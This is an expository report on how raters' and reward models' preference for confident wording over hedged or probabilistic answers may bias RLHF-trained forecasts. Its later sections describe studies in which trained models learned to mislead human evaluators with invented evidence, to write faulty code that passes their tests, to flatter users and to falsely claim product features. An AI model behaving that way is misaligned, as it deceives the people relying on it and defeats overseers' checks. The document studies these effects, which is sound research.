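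PluriHarms contains no repeated items, so Ghafouri and colleagues could not measure consistency by checking whether raters scored the same item the same way twice. Instead, they compared how much a rater's scores varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. By this measure, someone who thinks that privacy requests range from harmless to dangerous could count as inconsistent while holding firm and sensible views. Dropping either the more or the less consistent raters also changed verdicts. In a simulation with panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

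A non-attitude differs from a belief-revision bias because a biased rater has a belief and should make roughly the same mistake again. Suppose 65% of choices favour "almost certainly" over "about 70%". If 65 raters in 100 always prefer it and 35 never do, everyone will make the same choice when they see the pair again. If every rater instead picks it with a 65% chance each time, only 54.5% of repeat choices will match the first. The reward model would fit the same gap of 0.62 in both cases. Telling them apart takes data that ordinary preference datasets lack:

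| Change to the task | Biased belief revision | Preference constructed on the spot | Non-attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later | Mostly the same choice | Choice may change | Little better than chance |
| Reword the answers but keep the forecasts | Mostly the same choice | Choice may follow the wording | Little better than chance |
| Strengthen the evidence but keep the forecasts | Choice shifts too early or too late | Choice shifts if the evidence stands out | No regular shift |

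Developers would also need to swap the order of the answers, because a rater who always picks the first one can look consistent without reading either. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats. They estimate that repeating 5% would cost $250 on a $5,000 job.

Repeating comparisons would not reveal a rater who consistently takes "better" to mean "more decisive", because that rater's choices would look just like those of someone who over-reacts to evidence. Asking raters for their own probability before they choose would help, since a rater who believes 60% and still picks the 95% answer is judging something other than closeness to the truth.

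### Errors that distrust does not explain

Distrust should matter less when researchers state how reliable the source is and pay for accuracy. In the face experiment, Kovach and colleagues paid for accuracy, and stating the AI's reliability still made little difference. Participants may not have fully believed the stated figures, but the informed group later estimated the AI's accuracy at 68%. Even that would justify moving from 45% to about 63% if the AI's evidence were independent of the participant's, and participants averaged 53%. A sceptic could still attribute the remaining gap to overlap in the information the AI and the participant used from the photograph.

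Over-reaction is harder for the sceptics to explain, because doubting a source can only weaken its evidence. Doubt can't explain why Augenblick and colleagues' card players over-reacted to weak cards. It also can't explain the gap that Fan and colleagues found between judging a firm and forecasting its growth, since distrust of the growth figure should have made both answers less extreme.

The Danish physicians who counted a dipstick result twice were rational to do so only if they disbelieved repeated reminders. The students who graded diagnoses of twins had seen all of the physician's evidence, so doubts about what the physician knew can't explain their outcome bias.

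## Do raters and reward models favour confident wording?

Theories of belief revision and studies of wording seem to predict opposite mistakes. If raters treat strong evidence as weaker than it is, as Augenblick and colleagues' card players did, a rater who starts near 50% will prefer forecasts that are too close to 50%. Studies of wording have mostly found a preference for answers that sound confident.

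Some of this evidence is closer to preference grading than anything in the earlier sections. It includes records used to train a real reward model and crowdworkers' grades of AI answers. The rest comes from reward models, AI judges and people using an AI. Almost none of the evidence concerns forecasts, because researchers have mostly used factual questions whose answers they could check.

### Hedges in preference datasets

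In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets used to train an open reward model, which included comparisons from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted how often hedges ("I'm not sure, maybe") and expressions of certainty ("I'm 100% certain") appeared in the texts that raters chose and in those they rejected.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
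| Contain a hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain an expression of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedges and expressions of certainty were both more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 8% less often than texts expressing certainty, and chose either kind 9% less often than plain texts with neither. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

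The bias in these records is small. Every comparison produces one chosen and one rejected text, so the table implies that raters chose about 47% of the texts with a hedge and about 48% of the texts with an expression of certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with c = 1, a 9% disadvantage corresponds to a reward gap between 0.09 and 0.18, depending on how one reads the percentage, compared with 0.62 for the 65–35 split in the tram example.

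Raters' apparent preference for confident wording may really be a preference for correct answers. Models hedge more when they don't know the answer, so hedged answers are worse on average. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, 32% of answers with hedges were right, compared with 53% of answers that expressed certainty. A rater who ignored the wording and chose correct answers would also reject more of the hedged ones.

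### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told several models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who graded the answers. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained particular kinds of error. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error, to estimate how many errors there really were.

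| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers' rate of factual errors, compared with the researchers' | Average quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 5 points too low | 2.95 |
| None | 16 points too low | 3.75 |
| Be assertive | 22 points too low | 3.84 |

Crowdworkers missed errors in all three groups of answers, but they missed the most in assertive ones. Hosking and colleagues counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more in the cautious ones. The researchers think the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims. They knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, and they acknowledge that their ratings aren't strictly unbiased.

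As in the preference datasets, caution lowered an answer's quality rating by more (0.8 points) than assertiveness raised it (0.09). But the instruction to be cautious also changed what the models said. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and one model, asked how to make sloe gin, said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of this analysis, but a cautious answer can be less useful without being a refusal. Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward an assertive tone, or they may perceive good answers as more assertive.

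The missed errors are the more worrying result for forecasts, because nobody can look up the result of next month's council vote. If an assertive tone makes people less suspicious of claims they could check, such as one about sloe gin, it may reduce their suspicion of forecasts at least as much.

### People using an AI

Hedges change whether people rely on an answer. In another part of their study, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, along with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when it claimed to be certain or used a plain opening such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it hedged. So people treat a plain answer as a confident one, and raters who compare a plain answer with a hedged one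 are already comparing confidence with doubt.

People tend to trust an AI too much unless it hedges. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that users who read a model's ordinary explanations overestimated its accuracy, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Hedges can reduce this excess trust. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some worked without an AI, and the others saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on half the questions. In two groups, the researchers added hedges to half the answers at random, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

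| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Wanted to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| "I'm not sure, but …" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| "It's unclear, but …" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal ones had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Participants must have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes, because disagreeing at random with an AI that is right half the time wouldn't have made them more accurate. Based on the averages, agreement with wrong answers fell from roughly 67% to 52%, while agreement with right answers stayed above 90%. Participants who saw first-person hedges also searched the internet more often when an answer was hedged (34%) than when it wasn't (23%).

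The last column matters more for preference data. "I'm not sure, but" helped participants most, but it was also the wording that made them less willing to use the AI. This fits Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people rated human advisers lower for using the same phrase. If raters grade answers by how much they would like to use the AI, they may reject answers that would have served them better. However, Kim and colleagues asked participants about the AI as a whole, after eight questions, and participants never compared a hedged answer with a plain one.

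### Well-placed and badly placed hedges

Hedges are most useful when they appear on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 210 British adults and recordings of a game in which a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI tries to pick that piece. Participants read the exchange, judged how likely the AI was to have picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move. Only one of the five groups could see the board.

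The AI picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Participants who saw its ordinary messages but not the board put the chance that it was right at 78% on average. They accepted 78% of the wrong moves and about the same share of the right ones. Adding an exact description of the chosen piece helped, because participants could compare it with what the person had asked for.

Poelitz and colleagues then added hedges to these descriptions. In one group, they put hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In another, they based the hedges on the AI's own uncertainty, adding one whenever its stated beliefs were spread widely over several pieces.

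| Move | Accepted without a hedge | Accepted with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedge placed by the researchers | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedge triggered by the AI's uncertainty | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedge triggered by the AI's uncertainty | 87% | 49% |

The researchers' hedges cut acceptance of wrong moves by 25 percentage points. Acceptance of right moves, which never had a hedge in this group, went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The hedges based on the AI's uncertainty had no significant effect on acceptance of wrong moves. They also appeared on 13 right moves, where acceptance dropped by 38 points, but the comparison is too small to treat that drop as more than a warning.

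The two kinds of hedge had the same wording, and participants responded to them about equally. Judging by the average ratings in both groups, a hedge roughly halved the odds people gave to the piece being right. But the researchers' hedges were conclusive, because they appeared only on wrong moves. The AI's own hedges were almost worthless, because 69% of the moves they marked were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves, a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 against the move. So participants under-reacted to the strong signal and over-reacted to the weak one, as in the card games. It would be harsh to call this a bias here, though, since each participant saw only one kind of hedge and could not know how reliable it was.

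A preference rater is in the same position. The rater usually can't tell whether an AI hedges mainly when it is wrong, in which case penalising a hedge is sensible, or at random, in which case it is unfair.

### What reward models score highly

Zhou and colleagues found a much stronger bias against hedged wording in the open reward model than in the four preference datasets it was trained on. They tested the model with 183 questions about capitals and 30 ways of beginning an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. With c = 1, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that the reward model predicts a win for the plain opening more than 99% of the time, whereas raters chose hedged texts only slightly less often. Part of the gap may come from the test, because the reward model was scoring fragments such as "I think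 it's" without an answer.

A numerical confidence score can have the same effect as confident wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) took pairs of answers from a standard test of reward models, in which one answer is known to be better, and appended a line giving the AI's confidence in its answer from 0 to 10. High scores ran from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3. The paper tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, a language model that can also serve as one. The table shows how often the first version scored higher than the second.

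| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer with high confidence, against the same answer with low confidence | 97% | 60% |
| Worse answer with high confidence, against the same answer with low confidence | 87% | 59% |
| Worse answer with high confidence, against better answer with low confidence | 59% | 36% |
| Worse answer, against better answer, no confidence given | 8% | 25% |

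A good answer should score higher with high confidence, so the first row isn't evidence of a fault, even though it has the most lopsided result (2,884 pairs to 89 for ArmoRM). The second row is evidence of bias, because a worse answer should score higher with low confidence, and with ArmoRM it did so only 13% of the time. In the third row, adding misplaced confidence scores made ArmoRM choose the worse answer in most pairs, up from only 8% without them. Tulu 2 DPO had a much weaker bias in the same direction, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the model.

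Newer reward models still favour confident wording. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including one at the top of a leading ranking, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". They argue that a reward model that can answer the question should rank the direct right answer first, then the hedged right answer, the hedged wrong answer and the direct wrong answer. The Brier score gives the same order. If a direct answer means 100% confidence and a hedged one 70%, the four scores are 0, 0.09, 0.49 and 1.

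All five reward models broke this order, scoring direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones more than half the time. Hedging the right answer also reduced their accuracy in choosing it over a direct wrong answer by 22.6% on average.

Fein and colleagues also tested the same five reward models on answers labelled "confidence: low", "medium" or "high". They measured the correlation between the label that earned the highest score and whether the answer was correct. It ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the five models, where 1 would be perfect. So each reward model had trouble with both hedged wording and stated confidence, although the three labels are much cruder than percentages.

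### Why vague answers can also win

Reward models may penalise doubt, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that they favour vagueness. The researchers had an AI rewrite answers to research questions so that each made many general claims instead of a few specific ones. They compared the scores of four reward models with the majority vote of three people on each pair of answers. The reward models disagreed with the people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. Three AI systems acting as judges also chose vague answers more often than people did.

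The two results are compatible because vagueness in this study has nothing to do with expressing doubt. One of the examples concerns the benefits of exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one is that it "supports health, and enhances well-being". Neither contains a hedge, and the vague answer sounds, if anything, more certain. The two features can vary separately, as four possible answers about the tram line show:

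| | No hedge | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | "The council will approve the line in October." | "I'm not sure, but the council will probably approve the line in October." |
| Vague | "The line has broad support and many factors favour it." | "The line may have some support." |

A hedge lowers the writer's commitment to a claim, while vagueness makes the claim so broad that it can hardly turn out false. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalised vague statements less in training data because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A reward model that learned to penalise hedging and favour vagueness would give its highest score to a vague, unhedged answer. It would give a low score to a calibrated forecast such as "about 70% by the end of the year", which is openly uncertain and specific enough to turn out false. This prediction combines the results of two separate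 studies, neither of which varied hedging and vagueness together.

Reward models favoured vague answers, but people did not. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features of answers: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. Evidence that reward models favour a kind of wording is therefore weak evidence that the people who supplied the preference data do.

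### Confidence as a tie-breaker

Developers also use AI judges to compare answers, often in place of human raters. Earlier research on the EMBER benchmark found that these judges mark down hedged answers, whether they score one answer at a time or compare two. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) expected to find the same in more languages. They wrote 320 short factual questions and gave each question right and wrong answers, with and without hedges, in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). They gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, the correct answer to each question.

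Datta and Baitalik found no penalty for hedging in a set of 5,120 answers, where the judge accepted 99.8% of right answers without hedges and 99.9% of those with them. Their earlier pilot with 80 answers had seemed to show a penalty, as the judge accepted 95% of right answers without a hedge and only 60% of those with one. But some of the pilot's Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous, so the judge could have misread them, and Datta and Baitalik rewrote the answers for the larger set. Other studies that add hedges by template could also have unnatural or ambiguous wording.

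The penalty returned when the judge had to compare two answers:

| Pair | Direct answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, direct answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

Confident wording almost never led the judge to choose a wrong answer. But when both answers were right, it chose the directly worded one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs, even though it could have declared a tie, as it usually did when both were wrong. The test covered only one judge, and the reference answer it was given was probably phrased directly, which may have favoured direct answers.

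This bias appeared in comparisons, which are the source of most preference data. In the third row, the judge resisted confident wrong answers because it could identify the right one. That is reassuring for factual questions, but much less so for forecasts. Before the council votes, nobody can check a forecast against the correct answer, and two forecasts that give the same reasons can look equally good. If raters or judges use confidence to break ties, they will often do so when comparing forecasts about open questions.

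### What number does a reader hear in "probably"?

A rater might reject a hedged forecast because they interpret its wording as a different probability from the one the AI meant, not because they dislike hedges. The US intelligence directive ICD 203 defines "probable" as a chance between 55% and 80%, but that range is wide and most raters have never read the directive.

Suppose two raters both believe there is an 80% chance that the council will approve a tram line, and each chooses the answer closer to that belief. One answer says the council will probably approve the line, and the other says it almost certainly will. Both raters read "almost certainly" as 95%, but the first reads "probably" as 80% and the second reads it as 55%. The first rater therefore chooses "probably", while the second chooses "almost certainly" because 95% is closer to 80% than 55% is. The hedged answer gets one win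 and one loss in the preference data, even though the raters agree about the tram line and neither prefers confident wording for its own sake.

An older dataset records how 123 people scored 18 expressions of uncertainty, including "probably". Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a much larger dataset in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had four AI models answer factual questions at five levels of confidence, from high to completely uncertain, and took 10,000 of the resulting sentences. Five crowdworkers scored each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded.

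To clean the data, Tao and colleagues identified the crowdworkers who followed instructions most reliably, and kept only scores within one standard deviation of that group's average for each level of confidence. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, about a quarter. If all the crowdworkers had read the sentences as the reliable ones did, and the scores had followed a bell curve, about two thirds would have been kept. Some of the discarded scores were surely careless, but others may have come from people who interpreted the same words differently. The final set of 1,622 sentences, each with at least three remaining scores, therefore understates how much readers differ.

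The average reading is fairly predictable. A small model that Tao and colleagues trained on these scores came within about 7 points of the average on new sentences, while GPT-5, asked directly, was off by about 14. A developer could use such a model to turn hedges into numbers, but the numbers would reflect an average rater's reading after filtering had removed most of the disagreement. Hedges are also unreliable when models write them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) found that nine language models often chose verbal labels that didn't fit the probabilities they were given.

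How confident an answer sounds also differs from how likely readers think it is to be right. In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues asked participants to rate both. On the wrong moves that the researchers marked, a hedge lowered the AI's apparent confidence from 87 to 36 out of 100, but it lowered participants' own estimate that the piece was right much less, from 63 to 46. A dataset that scores only how confident a sentence sounds would not capture this difference.

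### Percentages and wording

Nearly all the human evidence concerns wording. The preference datasets, the crowdworkers' grades and the experiments with people using an AI compared hedged or cautious answers with plain or assertive ones. None asked people to choose between, say, 70% and 95%. The evidence for a pull towards the middle comes from people estimating probabilities themselves, not from people grading answers. Among the tests of reward models, Leng and colleagues used numbers, but only for how confident the AI was in its answer, not for how likely an event was.

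None of these studies measured both effects in the same human raters. Fein and colleagues come closest among the reward-model studies, having tested hedges and confidence labels on the same five models. The closest study of people is Gaertig and Simmons's work on sports advice, which suggests that people can accept an uncertain forecast while objecting to an adviser who sounds unsure.

If preference raters are similar, they can favour both moderate probabilities and confident wording. A rater who reaches only 83% when the evidence justifies 90% will pick an answer of 80% over one of 90%. The same rater may well prefer "90%" to "I'm not sure, but 90%". An AI trained on both choices would learn to state moderate probabilities without hedging.

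The original tram answers can't separate these effects, because "almost certainly" both implies a higher probability than 70% and sounds more confident. A cleaner test would use four answers, stating 70% or 95% with or without "I'm not sure, but", and would ask raters for their own probability before they chose.

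## Does the bias survive averaging and training?

Developers usually pool judgments from many raters and train on the result, which removes some errors and keeps others. The evidence comes from calculations, training experiments with factual questions and shopping advice, and forecasting tournaments. None of the experiments trained an AI on people's choices between forecasts.

### Individual error and shared bias

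A rater's judgment of how much better one answer is than another has three parts:

judgment = truth + shared bias + individual error

Individual errors vary from rater to rater and average zero, so averaging n independent raters shrinks the typical error in proportion to 1/√n, but it doesn't reduce a bias they all share. Suppose two answers about the tram line are equally good, raters share a bias of 0.4 points towards the bolder one, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of 25 raters will typically land within 0.4 points of 0.4, so the bias could be mistaken for chance. The average of 2,500 raters will typically land within 0.04 points of 0.4, even though the true difference in quality is zero.

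Individual error can be large. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people choose between AI answers to their own past questions, then repeat the choices three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, with 74% agreement where the original preference was strong and 59% where it was slight. Ignoring ties, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, and the answers differed in their use of personal information, not in their forecasts.

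People may also be only weakly committed to their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 crowdworkers to choose between AI answers and justify each choice. In 200 cases, the justification page showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. The workers did not report 91% of these swaps.

Random errors do limited damage. If 80% of raters prefer an answer and a fifth of the labels flip at random, the recorded preference falls to 68%, but the same answer still has a majority. Wu flipped labels at random in a public preference dataset and trained two reward models on the results. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers for one model, while the other required flipping 33%.

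Consistent errors on close comparisons did far more harm. When Wu reversed the preferences in the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps, most of the signal remained, but reversing the 30% with the smallest gaps removed nearly all of it. Comparisons between forecasts of undecided events are often close, because raters have no outcome to check the forecasts against.

Developers may not notice either kind of error. With 10% of labels flipped at random, the reward model's accuracy at predicting choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A shared bias would be even harder to detect from accuracy, because the test labels contain it too.

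Majority voting can enlarge a bias. If each rater independently picks the bolder of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a majority of 5 raters picks it 68% of the time, a majority of 25 about 85%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

### From a 60% preference to a trained AI

A reward model trained on the individual choices, with c = 1, turns a 60% preference for the bolder answer into a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The developer then trains the AI to maximise this reward minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from its starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The odds of the bolder answer therefore rise by a factor of exp(0.405/λ), or 1.5^(1/λ).

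| Penalty weight λ | Odds of the bolder answer multiply by | Chance of the bolder answer, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |

With λ = 1, the trained AI reproduces the raters' 60–40 split. With λ = 0.1, a modest lean among raters becomes near-uniform behaviour.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are equally good and the only ones available, that the reward model fits the 60% exactly, and that training reaches the ideal solution. Real training often stops before that point. The value of λ also means little by itself, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ.

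The bias can do as much harm when it has no visible effect. Suppose the cautious answer deserves a reward 0.405 higher than the bold one, but the raters' bias toward the bold answer cancels this advantage. The raters then split 50–50, and training leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged. Without the bias, training with λ = 0.1 would have multiplied the odds of the cautious answer over the bold one by 58.

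### When training amplifies a bias

Real answers come in many versions, and boldness is only one of the things that affect their reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in this more general case. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their theorem applies to any trait that an answer can have. Training makes the trait more common exactly when

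average of exp(reward/λ) over answers with the trait > average of exp(reward/λ) over answers without it

Both averages weight each answer by how often the AI gave it before training. When λ is large, training changes the AI only slightly, and the condition reduces to comparing average rewards.

The condition for slight training can also be checked from the raters' choices. For each pair of one bold and one cautious answer, the share of raters who prefer the bold one can be converted into log-odds. If the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive, slight training makes the AI bolder. This holds when the Bradley–Terry formula can describe the raters' preferences exactly. When it can't, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the formula's errors.

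A preference for bold answers in most pairs therefore does not guarantee that training will make the AI bolder. Suppose raters prefer bold answers 60–40, except that one bold answer in five contains an obvious blunder and loses 99–1. The average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.405 − 0.2 × 4.60, or about −0.59, so slight training should make the AI more cautious. With slight training (λ = 5), the odds of a bold answer fall by about 5%. With strong training (λ = 0.1), they rise 46-fold, because the training removes the blunders and keeps the other bold answers. A developer who sees boldness fall early in training therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling.

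The effect of training also depends on p, the share of the starting AI's answers that already have the trait. With light training, this share changes in proportion to p(1 − p), so an AI that is bold 1% of the time changes about 1/25 as much as one that is bold half the time. Strong training can still make a rare trait common, since multiplying the odds by 58 raises the share from 1% to 37%.

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions by adding a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had an AI write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on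 questions where agreement had earned the higher average reward, and less sycophantic where correction had.

Training against a reward model can thus push answers towards or away from the truth, and on most of these questions it pushed them towards it. But these questions had known answers, which a reward model can learn to recognise, and this helps offset raters' bias. Forecasts about undecided events lack this safeguard because their correct answers are not yet known.

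### Can a large workforce dilute the bias?

Only some raters may have the bias, and the other raters' judgments might outweigh it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) answer this objection for a different bias in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that raters who work under prolonged stress come to prefer emotionally validating answers.

If a fraction f of the judgments come from affected raters, and the bias raises their chance of choosing a particular answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a 50–50 comparison becomes 53–47. The reward gap is then 0.12, and with λ = 0.1 the odds of the favoured answer more than triple. The unaffected raters dilute the bias from 15 points to 3, but hiring more raters from the same mix won't dilute it further.

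Raters who share an employer, instructions and a schedule may also make the same errors at the same time. The standard way to estimate the equivalent number of independent raters in survey research is to divide the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to measure.

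With the same correlation, 25 raters from one group in the majority-vote example would behave roughly like 7 independent raters, so their majority would pick the bolder answer about 71% of the time instead of 85%.

All the values in this argument are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit but report no data from preference raters, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among those raters. Most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. But the arithmetic doesn't depend on stress, and would also apply to a workforce in which one rater in five favours confident wording.

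### Training an AI to win approval

A biased reward does more damage if the AI learns to exploit the raters' weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in two tasks. In one, an AI answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to check a program written by an AI. The researchers trained the story AI twice, once with a reward model based on general preference data and once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming AI for passing two simple tests.

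| | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The AI systems gave correct answers barely more often than before. The story AI had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming AI had learned to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests.

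Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models had never received the stories at all, so they had no way to reward the AI for being right, and the AI could not learn to answer correctly.

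Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer AI that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer AI, accuracy stayed near chance, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the AI learned so little, but probably not why accuracy fell in the original set-up. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the study with human raters. They report that the original researchers defend limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation.

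The criticism seems right for most factual questions, since a developer can usually supply the relevant text. But no developer can show a rater or a reward model the result of a vote that hasn't happened, so training on open forecasts is somewhat like training on the shortened stories, though a careful rater can still use base rates and other evidence to judge a forecast.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what an AI says when a fact is unavailable. An AI shopping assistant helped users who wanted a product with a particular feature, but in some cases its information didn't show whether the cheapest product had that feature. The table shows what the assistant said in those cases, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

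| Assistant's statement about the unknown feature | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Uncertain | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| The product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |

Training nearly eliminated the honest answer. When the assistant's information showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate of false claims that the product had it also rose, from 11.8% to 67.9%. Liang and colleagues also estimated the AI's internal probabilities, and concluded that training had weakened the link between those probabilities and its claims more than it had changed the probabilities.

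Of these experiments, this one is the most relevant to the worry about forecasts, because the AI learned to sound sure when it should have expressed doubt. But the results in the table come from a small model, Llama-3-8b, and the training rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. Chandna and colleagues stress that this differs from rewarding the choices of paid raters, who have less reason to want a particular answer to be true.

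### Pooling probabilities instead of votes

If raters gave probabilities, a developer could try to correct them before training on them. One common way to combine probabilities is to average their log-odds. If two raters say 60% and 90%, their log-odds are 0.41 and 2.20, and the average is 1.30, which corresponds to 79%. The developer can then extremise the forecast, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number above 1 to push the forecast away from 50%. A multiplier of 1.5 would turn 79% into 88%.

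Jonathan Baron and colleagues (2014) gave two reasons why extremising helps, one of which is that errors near the ends of the probability scale are mostly towards the middle. Someone who should say 98% can be 20 points too low but only 2 points too high, so an average of noisy probabilities falls too close to 50%. Averaging in log-odds reduces this problem because that scale has no ends.

The other reason is that each forecaster may know only part of the evidence. Suppose five people start at 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each correctly says 67%, so their average is 67%. But the five pieces together give odds of 32 to 1, or 97%. Multiplying the average log-odds by 5 recovers this figure. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) treat each forecaster's log-odds as a shrunken, noisy version of the correct value, and estimate the multiplier from questions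 whose outcomes are known.

The argument from scattered evidence is much weaker for preference raters because they all read the same pair of answers. If five raters have all seen the same piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2, their average of 67% is already correct, and any multiplier above 1 would make it too high.

Extremising could still help when raters under-react to strong evidence, which adding more raters would not fix. Augenblick and colleagues show that their power law holds across people as well as for one person over time. If raters independently estimate a signal's strength, S, their average converges on k·S^β rather than S. If they all overlook the same feature of a piece of evidence, their average for that piece can be even further from S.

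A single multiplier can't undo a power law. With the card-game values of k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, evidence that justifies 90% takes raters from 50% to about 83%. Multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 restores 90%. But the same multiplier turns a weak-evidence judgment of 56% into 58%, when the right answer is 54.5%. Inverting the curve corrects both:

S = (perceived S / k)^(1/β)

Perceived strength is the change in a rater's log-odds, so the calculation also requires their starting belief. The last row of the table shows the calculation for the rater who starts at 20% and reads about the committee's endorsement of the tram line.

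| Starting belief | Likelihood ratio | Correct belief | Raters' belief | Multiplied by 1.37 | Curve inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 54.5% | 56% | 58% | 54.5% |
| 50% | 9 | 90% | 83% | 90% | 90% |
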